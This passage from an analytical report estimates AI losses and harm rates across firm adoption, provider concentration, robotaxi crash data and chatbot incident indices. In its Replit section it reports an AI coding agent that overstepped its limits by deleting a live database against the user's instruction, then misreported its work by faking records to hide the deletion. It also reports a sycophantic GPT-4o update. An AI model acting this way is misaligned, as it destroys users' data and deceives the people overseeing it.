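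Enterprise spending on AI has also grown much faster than adoption. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in the 11 months to October 2026, a 1.4-fold increase. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts enterprise spending on AI at $33 billion in 2025 and $177 billion by September 2026, a 5.4-fold increase. Although the two figures cover different groups of firms, the gap suggests that most of the extra spending came from deeper use rather than new users. A firm can also depend on AI without using any, if its bank or software supplier uses it.

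Adoption figures, though, overstate how much many firms depend on AI. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. In the Census data, 57 per cent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. For such firms, a day without AI would probably be only a nuisance. Kharazian finds that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. A severity estimate based on the average firm would be too high for most firms and far too low for that 1 per cent.

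### One fault, many firms

Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses for many users or firms at once. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $10,000 to an AI failure. If the failures are unrelated, about ten firms lose money each year and the total is around $100,000. If all 1,000 firms use the same provider and only a fault at that provider can cause the loss, the total is zero in most years and $10 million in about one year in 100. The long-run average is $100,000 a year either way, but anyone who had set aside that much would be $9.9 million short in a bad year.

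Adding more firms doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the average loss per firm, which measures how far that average swings from year to year. If a shared fault has probability q and raises the expected loss per firm from m to M, then as the number of firms grows, the variance approaches

q × (1 − q) × (M − m)²

In the example, q is 0.01, m is zero and M is $10,000, so the variance is 990,000 and the standard deviation is about $995 per firm. This is about ten times the average loss of $100, whether the provider has a thousand customers or a million.

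Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 55 kinds of AI threat in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* and concluded that reliance on a few model providers was the clearest new problem for insurers. Unlike a hurricane, which damages one stretch of coast, a faulty model can affect customers in every industry and country on the same day. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system, has also identified reliance on a few providers as a possible source of systemic risk.

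Trout and colleagues say three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind over 80 per cent of deployments. According to newer figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, the three companies took 95 per cent of enterprise spending on API access to models in 2026, up from 88 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 per cent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9. If API spending grew 5.4-fold, as enterprise AI spending did overall, spending with Anthropic, the largest provider, grew 7.4-fold in a year (5.4 × 55 ÷ 40).

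The market is probably less concentrated than spending figures make it look. Menlo Ventures also reports that open-source models, which firms can run on their own machines, account for 4 per cent of spending but 19 per cent of use. Of the 162 firms in Marshall's survey that named their main platform for building agents, 33 per cent named OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic, or 68 per cent together. A fault at Google could therefore affect many more firms than its 9 per cent share of API spending suggests.

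Trout and colleagues list two things that limit the damage from a fault at one provider: each provider runs several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another company ready to take over. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models from different developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. A backup is less useful against a mistake that both models make than against an outage.

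The best precedent for the size of such a loss is a non-AI failure in July 2024, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Trout and colleagues put the losses in the United States at tens of billions of dollars. A model provider's update can reach thousands of firms just as quickly. A faulty one might cost less, since many firms can manage without AI for a day. But CrowdStrike's customers knew at once that something was wrong because their screens went blue, whereas a faulty agent may produce plausible wrong answers for weeks, and the losses would grow until somebody noticed.

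### Air Canada: an error that repeats with each conversation

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist. A Canadian tribunal later held the airline liable and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. A wrong answer of this kind costs about as much as the discount it promises, so apart from inflation each one would cost much the same today. However, the number of wrong answers could have grown.

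The best denominator is the number of conversations in which a customer asks a chatbot about a refund or a discount. Air Canada's passengers probably ask about as many of these questions as they did in 2022, so for the airline alone, g depends mostly on how much the chatbot's share of them has grown. g is about 1 if the chatbot already handled nearly all of them in 2022, and 10 if it handled a tenth then and handles all of them now. The restated annual loss is therefore between C$812 and C$8,120.

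For all companies together, the growth factor g must be larger, because far fewer of them had such chatbots in 2022. There are two weak proxies for it. ChatGPT's weekly users have grown 12-fold since November 2023, and Menlo Ventures estimates that enterprise spending on AI has grown roughly 100-fold since 2023. Multiplying the cost of this one case by these factors gives a range of C$9,744 to about C$81,000 a year.

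All four answers are based on the guess that chatbots still invent policies as often as they did in 2022. The original figure of C$812 is also too small, because few customers would go to a tribunal over a refund. If the chatbot gave the same answer to everyone who asked the same question, the airline's customers lost many times that amount in total.

### Replit: a loss set by what the agent controls

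In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database behind a working application. Trout and colleagues write that the agent's user had told it not to make any changes, and that it faked about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, later recovered the data, so the lasting loss was small.

The number of people using Replit had no effect on this loss, since one agent deleted one database. A better denominator for a single accident is the value of the data that the agent can delete:

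loss = value of the data × share that nobody can recover + cost of the downtime

Suppose an AI agent deletes a database that would cost $100,000 to recreate. If a backup restores 90 per cent of it and the downtime costs $5,000, the loss is $15,000. If the same agent deleted a $2 million database with no backup, and the downtime cost $50,000, the loss would be $2.05 million, or about 137 times as much. These figures are invented, but they show why permissions and backups can matter more than growth in use.

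The losses from a year of such accidents also depend on how many agents can reach live data. Menlo Ventures reports that spending on the AI labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. This puts g between 2.9 and 24. The lower end probably fits Replit better, because Replit belongs to the rest of the market. If the average agent also controls data worth twice as much as in 2025, a year's losses would be 5.8 to 48 times as large.

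The doubling in value is a guess, and so is the assumption that agents delete databases as often per dollar of spending as they did in 2025. Xu and colleagues cite other cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted production databases or wiped users' home directories, so the Replit accident was not a one-off, but there are too few cases to estimate a rate.

### GPT-4o: one change that reaches everyone

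In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, to be more flattering and agreeable. Many people found the updated model sycophantic, and it could reinforce users' delusions. The company withdrew the update a week later, according to Trout and colleagues.

The denominator here is ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 300 million in January 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The update came out between those dates, so growth to today's 1.2 billion gives a g of between 1.5 and 4. As with Discord's mistaken bans, this growth makes each bad update more severe but probably doesn't make bad updates more frequent.

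The update has no agreed dollar cost, but the number of vulnerable people it reached can serve as a proxy. OpenAI has reported that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the update reached between 450,000 and 1.2 million such people in 2025 and would reach 1.8 million now. Most of them would probably not be harmed, but the number who would be is unknown.

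The result also depends on how quickly the company reacts. If OpenAI now had four times as many users but withdrew a bad update in two days instead of seven, users' total exposure time would be only 1.14 times as long (4 × 2 ÷ 7). But an update to a model that runs agents could change what they do with money and files as well as what they say.

### Are the worst losses getting larger?

Trout and colleagues think the largest losses from AI incidents have grown. Their sequence starts with Air Canada's refund in 2022. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, filed a lawsuit alleging that Google's AI search feature made false claims about it and cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful-death suits followed in 2025 and 2026, and Trout and colleagues expect that each could settle for millions or tens of millions. On these figures, the largest loss has grown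 more than 10,000-fold in about four years.

But this compares a tribunal's award with sums that plaintiffs claim or might receive. The three disputes concern different products and different kinds of harm, so they don't show that any one kind of failure has become more expensive. The sequence also holds only for generative AI, because an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, four years before the chatbot produced a false refund policy.

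The largest loss tends to rise with the number of incidents, even if a typical incident costs no more than before. If one incident in 1,000 costs at least $10 million, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 10 per cent with 100 incidents and 63 per cent with 1,000. Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140 per cent more than in 2024, so a record claim would be unsurprising even if the average claim had stayed the same.

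The average loss could even have fallen while the worst loss grew far larger. If 100,000 people each lost $100 to bad chatbot advice in a year when one company lost $5 million, the average loss would be about $150, or about a quarter of the C$812 (roughly US$600) that Air Canada had to pay.

Still, some reasons to expect worse accidents don't depend on lawsuits. A much larger share of the tools agents use can now change things, and experienced users check fewer of the agents' actions beforehand. Trout and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems' abilities improved faster than their reliability. These findings make a rise in the worst losses likely, but they don't give a multiplier for the average loss. Measuring a trend in average severity would take several years of settled claims for one kind of failure, such as wrong advice about refunds. Xu and colleagues note that no such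 claims histories exist yet for AI agents.

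## What do crash rates of self-driving cars show?

Self-driving cars have a fuller accident record than most other AI systems. In the United States, companies must report their crashes, and the largest operator also publishes how far its cars drive. Researchers can therefore estimate harm per mile and see whether it changed as use grew.

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required reports of crashes in which a system that does all the driving was active within 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the rule, sets penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. California has required crash reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014.

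Mileage is harder to get. The federal order does not require companies to report it, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies do not. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the regulator NHTSA declined to start collecting mileage because it uses the reports to spot defects, not to compare technologies.

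### Twice the crashes on three times the miles

Mengesha and colleagues applied their SORT template to these reports. They counted 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly property damage. They estimated that self-driving cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The total nearly doubled while the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. Scaling the 2024 count by the growth in miles alone would have given a prediction of 1,762 incidents for 2025 (537 × 187 ÷ 57), 73 per cent too many.

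The crash counts come directly from the regulator, but the mileage is partly estimated. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), a trade group, publishes a running total about once a year: 44 million miles by June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Mengesha and colleagues interpolated linearly between these totals to estimate the 57 million miles for 2024 and a running total of about 113 million at the end of that year. ITS Digest's *AV Industry Passes 145 Million Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates the 70 million figure to April 2024, not June, but using that date changes the 2024 mileage by only a million or two.

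There was no industry total for the rest of 2025, so the estimate was based on Waymo's announcements of 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. A straight line between those figures gives about 170 million miles by December, which is close to Waymo's own figure of 170.7 million (Chowdhry, 2026).

The extrapolation from Waymo to the whole industry is much weaker. Waymo had driven about 49 per cent of the industry's miles by May 2025 and accounted for 68 per cent of the crash reports. Mengesha and colleagues averaged the two shares to estimate an industry total of about 300 million miles, then subtracted the 113 million driven before 2025. But a company's share of crashes matches its share of miles only if it crashes as often per mile as its competitors, and nobody knows whether Waymo does.

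The table shows how much the result changes under other assumptions. The fourth row uses Waymo's 170.7 million miles minus the roughly 50 million that IIHS counted up to the end of 2024.

| Assumption about 2025 | Miles in 2025 | Incidents per million miles | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo has 49% of all miles to date | 234 million | 4.4 | −54% |
| Average of the two shares, as published | 187 million | 5.4 | −42% |
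| Waymo has 68% of all miles to date | 137 million | 7.5 | −21% |
| No company but Waymo drove at all | 121 million | 8.4 | −10% |
| Mileage at which the rate would not have changed | 108 million | 9.4 | 0 |

An error in the 2025 mileage could make the fall much smaller but could hardly eliminate it, because Waymo alone drove more than 108 million miles. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for mileage errors of up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction and crash-count errors of up to 10 per cent. Based on those rough judgements, they estimated a 91 per cent chance that driving had grown while harm per mile fell.

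### A change in what companies must report

The 10 per cent allowance may be too small, because the reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report any crash that damaged property. Now they have to report a crash with damage of $1,000 or less and no serious consequences only if the self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, gives the example of a crash that a company no longer has to report, in which another vehicle hits a self-driving car and does less than $1,000 of damage.

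The amendment also ended most double reporting, in which two companies reported the same crash. NHTSA publishes the reports from before and after the change in separate files on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page. Mengesha and colleagues cite the 2023 version of the order and do not adjust for the change.

Both changes reduce the 2025 count, so some of the apparent fall is probably due to the new rules. For the rate to have stayed at 9.4, companies would have needed to report 1,762 incidents in 2025, 741 more than they did. If 60 per cent of the year's crashes happened after 16 June, the new rules would have had to exclude 70 per cent of those (741 ÷ 1,057). That seems too many, though minor crashes are very common. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. If the new rules excluded 30 per cent of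 the crashes after 16 June, the 2025 rate would have been about 6.7 under the old rules.

The 2024 count may also be too high. After deleting hundreds of duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, IIHS found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation on between 2021 and 2024. If 537 of them happened in 2024, only 199 happened in the earlier years, which seems low given that General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise was also running a fleet then. If a quarter of the 2024 reports were duplicates and few of the 2025 ones were, the rate fell by 23 per cent rather than 42.

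Crashes that set off an airbag are easier to compare over time, because companies had to report them both before and after the change. Waymo had 34 in its first 71.1 million driverless miles, or 0.48 per million. By June 2026 it had about 79 in 271.3 million miles, which means about 45 in the later 200.2 million, or 0.22 per million. If Waymo counted both periods in the same way, its rate of these more serious crashes fell by about half. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand times. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the national count, though it covers only one company.

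### News reports against California's mandatory record

California's crash reports can be used to test how reliable a news-based record is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares them month by month with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The paper gives the period covered by both records as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months.

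The news-based record had zero to four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, at a delay of two months, and it was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted every month in each record into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two sets of labels achieve:

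κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The news-based record had no incidents in 54 per cent of months, although California had at least one collision every month. A statistical search for abrupt shifts found five in California's reports and three in the news-based record, but only two matched. The news-based record did not show the mid-2023 shift that Abraham and colleagues link to Cruise's suspension.

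The number of news stories might track serious crashes more closely than it tracks all collisions, but the comparison did not test this. Still, a news count that misses most changes in the number of collisions is a poor number to multiply by any growth factor.

Abraham and colleagues then divided the news-based incidents by the miles that companies reported to California from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, and they concluded that the number of incidents was explained by more driving rather than worse driving. But the fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), because if there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep more than a quarter of the time.

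The mileage may also be incomplete. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports just over 9 million miles for the year to November 2025, but only for cars with testing permits. Waymo has driven 55 per cent of its driverless miles in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. If that share held in 2025, it drove about 67 million miles in California that year (0.55 × 121 million). Dividing crashes by test miles alone would leave out most of the driving.

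### Comparisons with human drivers

The 2024 rate of 9.4 incidents per million miles is not directly comparable with the rate for human drivers. IIHS compared Waymo with people driving in the same places, whose rate Electrek gives as 4.06 crashes per million miles. That figure includes only crashes reported to the police, while companies reported every crash, however minor. IIHS therefore read the 736 crash reports and judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported about 22 per cent of the crashes to the police. At that share, the 2024 rate would be about 2.1 per million miles.

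Only Waymo published enough mileage for a full comparison. It had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68 per cent below the human rate. It also had 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The real gap is probably larger, because about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported.

The newest figures come from Waymo itself and run to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 per cent lower. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses methods from peer-reviewed papers and publishes data that others can check. The most recent of those papers covered about 56 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

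Even with good data, it is easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed cars and its own miles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are compared with human drivers.

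### New cities, motorways and snow

Self-driving fleets are growing quickly. Waymo drove about 101 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 121 million in all of 2025. NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes a year under the current order, more than five times the 2025 count. The accuracy of that forecast depends partly on where the new miles are driven, because driving is much riskier in some places than in others.

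In the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, 3.4 times as many as in Phoenix (1.95). Waymo's rates vary less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and do not follow the human pattern. Human drivers have a much higher crash rate in San Francisco than in Los Angeles (6.71 against 2.49), while Waymo's is slightly lower in San Francisco (0.67 against 0.86). The human crash rate in a new city therefore does not reliably predict a self-driving car's crash rate there.

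A company's overall crash rate can also change with where it drives, even if its cars are just as safe. If Waymo drove half its miles in Austin and half in Los Angeles, its injury-crash rate would be 0.69. If it drove nine-tenths of them in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin, the rate would be 0.83, or 20 per cent higher.

Early crash rates from a new city are weak evidence because they cover few miles. IIHS found that Waymo crashed 4 per cent more often than people in Austin, but Collision Repair Mag notes that it had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average rate for the four cities, human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change the result greatly. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

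Neither comparison covers motorways, and Waymo's cities get hardly any snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Motorways have no junctions or pedestrians, so they may well have fewer crashes per mile, but the crashes happen at higher speeds. Adding motorway driving could therefore lower the overall crash rate while raising the number of deaths. Scaling up past crashes requires a separate rate and growth factor for each kind of road and weather, but companies do not publish mileage in that detail.

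### What a record of zero crashes can prove

In Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, Waymo lists no crashes at all with a serious injury or a death. The true rate could still be well above zero, because even a bad driver has a clean record over a short enough distance. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

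e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3/n

In Los Angeles, Waymo has driven 67.1 million miles, so the limit is 3 ÷ 67.1 = 0.045 serious crashes per million miles.

| City | Miles without a serious crash | Upper limit per million miles (3/n) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

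The three records with no serious crashes differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. In Los Angeles, even the upper limit is 70 per cent below the human rate. Atlanta's record is too short to rule out that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers there. Austin's upper limit is below the human rate, but one serious crash would raise it to about 4.7/n, or 0.23, which is above that rate. A past crash could still be added, because Waymo leaves a case out of this category until it has the police report.

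Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so estimating their rate takes more driving. With no deaths in 67.1 million miles, the upper limit for Los Angeles is about 4.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show that the rate is below one per 100 million, a company would need 300 million miles without a death, which is more than Waymo has driven in total.

The rule also assumes that past and future miles carry the same risk. That assumption is less reliable after a major software update, and it fails when the cars meet a new kind of road or weather. If a company has never driven in snow, n is zero for those conditions, and the rule gives no upper limit on the risk.

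## Are chatbots and other generative systems causing less harm per use?

Chatbots, image generators and AI agents have no public record comparable to the crash reports and mileage data for self-driving cars. Few laws require companies to report harm from these systems, and companies choose which usage figures to publish. Researchers have relied instead on news stories, lawsuits, moderation reports and test scores. Most of their results suggest that harm per use has fallen since 2023, but some of the apparent fall comes from how they built their estimates.

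### Incidents divided by use

In their July 2026 report on insuring AI agents, Trout and colleagues looked for AI's equivalent of deaths per mile driven. They combined four series into an index of incidents and five into an index of use. Each series starts at 1 in 2023, so a value of 3 in 2025 means it tripled.

| Index | Series | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database | Entries about generative or frontier AI |
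| Incidents | Lawsuits | Suits over generative or frontier AI, mostly in the United States |
| Incidents | OpenAI's disclosures | Notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, the company's own moderation actions, and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children |
| Incidents | Anthropic's disclosures | Banned accounts, and reports to the same centre |
| Use | Gemini | Monthly users |
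| Use | ChatGPT | Weekly users |
| Use | ChatGPT | Messages per day |
| Use | Tokens | Tokens that all providers' models process |
| Use | Enterprise spending | Yearly spending on access to frontier models, counted twice |

Spending counts twice because the other four measures of use mostly reflect consumers. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 per cent, to 19.6 per cent of their 2023 level (3.77 ÷ 19.26).

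Trout and colleagues then recalculated the result with one series missing at a time.

| | All series | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.77 | 2.54 (without OpenAI's disclosures) | 5.94 (without the AI Incident Database) |
| Usage index | 19.26 | 15.13 (without Gemini's users) | 33.58 (without ChatGPT's users) |
| Incidents per unit of use | 19.6% | 11.2% (without ChatGPT's users) | 30.9% (without the AI Incident Database) |

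Trout and colleagues also tried leaving out every possible pair, and incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of the 45 variants. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so only the companies' disclosures remained. In that variant the incident index rose sharply to 145.8, which they attribute to missing figures for 2023.

Some of these ranges don't fit the simple average the report describes. Dropping one of four positive numbers can raise their average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03, not 5.94. The 33.58 for use is also too high, since dropping one of six equally weighted series could give at most 23.1 (19.26 × 6 ÷ 5). Trout and colleagues may have treated the series with missing years differently. The direction of the trend is probably still right, but the exact ranges deserve little weight.

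Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI, so it benefits if insurers think the risk is manageable. But the same report argues that AI is becoming harder to insure, so the index isn't simply a sales pitch.

### How much of that fall is real?

A fall in 44 of 45 variants is limited evidence because all the variants reuse the same nine series, each with at most three yearly figures. Comparing the variants shows that no single odd series produced the result, but it would not expose a fault that several series share.

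Growing underreporting would be such a fault. For the true rate to have stayed the same, the share of harms that are recorded would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level, for example from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. That is a large drop in two years, but a record based on news reports could come close to it, because a newspaper that covers the first lawyer to cite an invented court case is unlikely to cover the thousandth. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the extra press attention AI now gets.

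The result also depends on the denominator. ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold between November 2023 and October 2025. Dividing the incident index by that growth alone would put the rate at 47 per cent of its 2023 level (3.77 ÷ 8), a fall of about half.

The incident index also counts more than harms. Anthropic may ban an account in response to harm or to prevent it, and a company that invests in detection will ban more accounts even if misuse hasn't changed. Trout and colleagues reason that this inflates the later figures, so the true fall could be larger than 80 per cent. The search terms that picked out 173 lawsuits from 2023 to 2025 included the names of training datasets, and at least one suit in the source database is a newspaper's copyright claim against OpenAI, a dispute over how the company trained its model that has little to do with how often people use it.

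Missing data weaken the baseline. OpenAI's Digital Services Act figures and the daily message counts begin only in 2024. Anthropic has no 2023 figure for bans and made no reports to the American centre that year, so a growth rate can't be calculated for either. Trout and colleagues sensibly excluded a bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links because it reflected a change of policy rather than a surge in harm. If included, it would have made up over 80 per cent of OpenAI's own moderation actions in 2024.

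Comparing OpenAI's moderation figures with ChatGPT's daily messages avoids several of these problems because both come from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, the moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by about 12 per cent. The full index fell by an average of 56 per cent a year (1 − √0.196). Better detection may hide some improvement in OpenAI's figures, but the estimated decline depends heavily on which series is used.

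Incidents per use have probably fallen, but the evidence does not show by how much. An analyst who used 0.196 as the change in harm rate would cut every restated loss from 2023 to about a fifth, even for harms that have not become rarer.

### Poor replies about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues avoided mixing different harms by choosing one: chatbots' poor replies to people who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Taking 0.15 per cent of American weekly users had given them about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. To estimate the harm, they assumed what share of the replies was poor, encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it:

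| Period | ChatGPT's default model | Assumed share of poor replies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to July 2025 | GPT-4o and earlier models | 60% |
| August to September 2025 | GPT-5 | 20% |
| October to December 2025 | Updated GPT-5 | 8% |

The calculation for each month is:

poor replies = weekly users × 0.15% × weeks in the month × share of poor replies

The share of poor replies is 60 per cent throughout 2024, so 4 million conversations give 2.4 million poor replies. In 2025 the share averages about a third, because the lowest shares apply to the months with the most users, and 12 million conversations give 4 million poor replies. Poor replies rose 1.7-fold while conversations tripled, so the rate fell to about 0.57 of its 2024 level (1.7 ÷ 3). The paper inverts this division, giving it as "3/1.7 = 0.55".

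The fall comes entirely from the assumed shares of poor replies, because dividing poor replies by conversations cancels out the number of users, the 0.15 per cent and the number of weeks. If the estimate of users were ten times too high, harm per conversation would still fall from 60 to 33 per cent.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91 per cent of cases when tested on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77 per cent for the first GPT-5. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". An answer could also fail the test without encouraging self-harm, because it had to meet several safety conditions.

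The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably far too high, but that alone would not change the trend. If poor replies were ten times rarer in ordinary use than in the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, and the rate would still fall by the same proportion.

OpenAI estimates that the share of inadequate replies about self-harm in real use fell by 65 per cent as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. This is close to the assumed drop from 20 to 8 per cent, which is a 60 per cent reduction, although OpenAI was measuring its own product.

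The earlier drop, from 60 per cent to 20, has weaker support. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about self-harm found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from GPT-5. The assumed shares fall by 87 per cent, from 60 per cent to 8. If they fell by 52 per cent instead, 29 per cent of replies would still be poor in late 2025. The clinicians' ratings are also uncertain, since any two experts agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

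Mengesha and colleagues also applied ChatGPT's shares to every other chatbot, while OpenAI's traffic was falling from around 80 per cent of the total to 60. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. The average across all chatbots could fall while the risk to those teenagers stayed the same.

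Comparing whole years hides what happened within 2025. If the number of American users grew steadily through the year, it was about 165 million in July and 243 million in December. Under the paper's assumptions, poor replies fell from about 640,000 in July to 125,000 in December. The estimate therefore shows harm rising until the summer and then dropping by 80 per cent, even though the yearly total went up. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such a reversal.

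### A 58.6 per cent chance of improvement

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated how likely it was that use had grown while harm per use fell, a combination they call "mitigating". They assumed that their harm figures could be off by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, and their exposure figures by up to a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from these ranges, mostly near the middle, and checked which way the trends went.

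| Classification | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | More use, less harm per use | 58.6% |
| Unclassifiable | Direction too uncertain | 31.6% |
| Escalating | More harm per use, with use steady or growing | 9.8% |

The 58.6 per cent is lower than the share of draws in which harm per use fell. Working through the paper's formula gives a fall in about 82 per cent of draws, a rise in 14 per cent and almost no change in the rest. The method subtracts the rises from the falls, lets only the difference, about 68 per cent, count towards any firm classification, and labels the remainder "unclassifiable".

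However, these probabilities measure the wrong uncertainty. The computer drew values for harm and exposure independently, but Mengesha and colleagues had calculated one from the other, so an error in the number of users would affect both equally and cancel out. The main uncertainty is whether poor replies became rarer in ordinary conversations, and the margins of error are only rough guesses about that.

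### Why failed attacks leave no denominator

Even an estimate this rough may be impossible for deliberate misuse, because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones but, unlike them, leave almost no record. A robotaxi's mileage includes every trip that ended safely, but a fraudster keeps no public log of the calls that people hung up on, and most of those people never report them.

Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem with AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. They used yearly reports on security incidents from Verizon, the telecoms company. Confirmed data breaches at these large firms fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 in the year after, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

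The figures for large firms cannot show how often attacks succeed. About 87 per cent of their recorded incidents were breaches in the first year and 96 per cent in the second. This is probably because banks deal with failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators, who supply Verizon's data, mainly after a breach, rather than because nearly every attack succeeds. The drop from 117 to 50 may also be noise, because the organisations that contribute data change each year and most breaches in the sector have no recorded firm size.

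The sources also didn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now involve AI in some way and declined to give a trend.

Investment scams that use deepfakes have better loss data. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. In 2025, about 4,400 of the complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Many victims wouldn't know a video was fake, so the true number is probably higher.

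But the change in harm per attempt depends on how much attempts grew. Complaints rose about 1.5-fold. If scammers made twice as many attempts, complaints per attempt fell by a quarter (1.5 ÷ 2), and if they made only 1.2 times as many, complaints per attempt rose by a quarter (1.5 ÷ 1.2). Security companies report that various kinds of deepfake attack rose by 300 to 1,300 per cent, over different periods and among different targets. Mengesha and colleagues thought attempts had probably grown faster than losses, but again gave no classification.

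### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfakes

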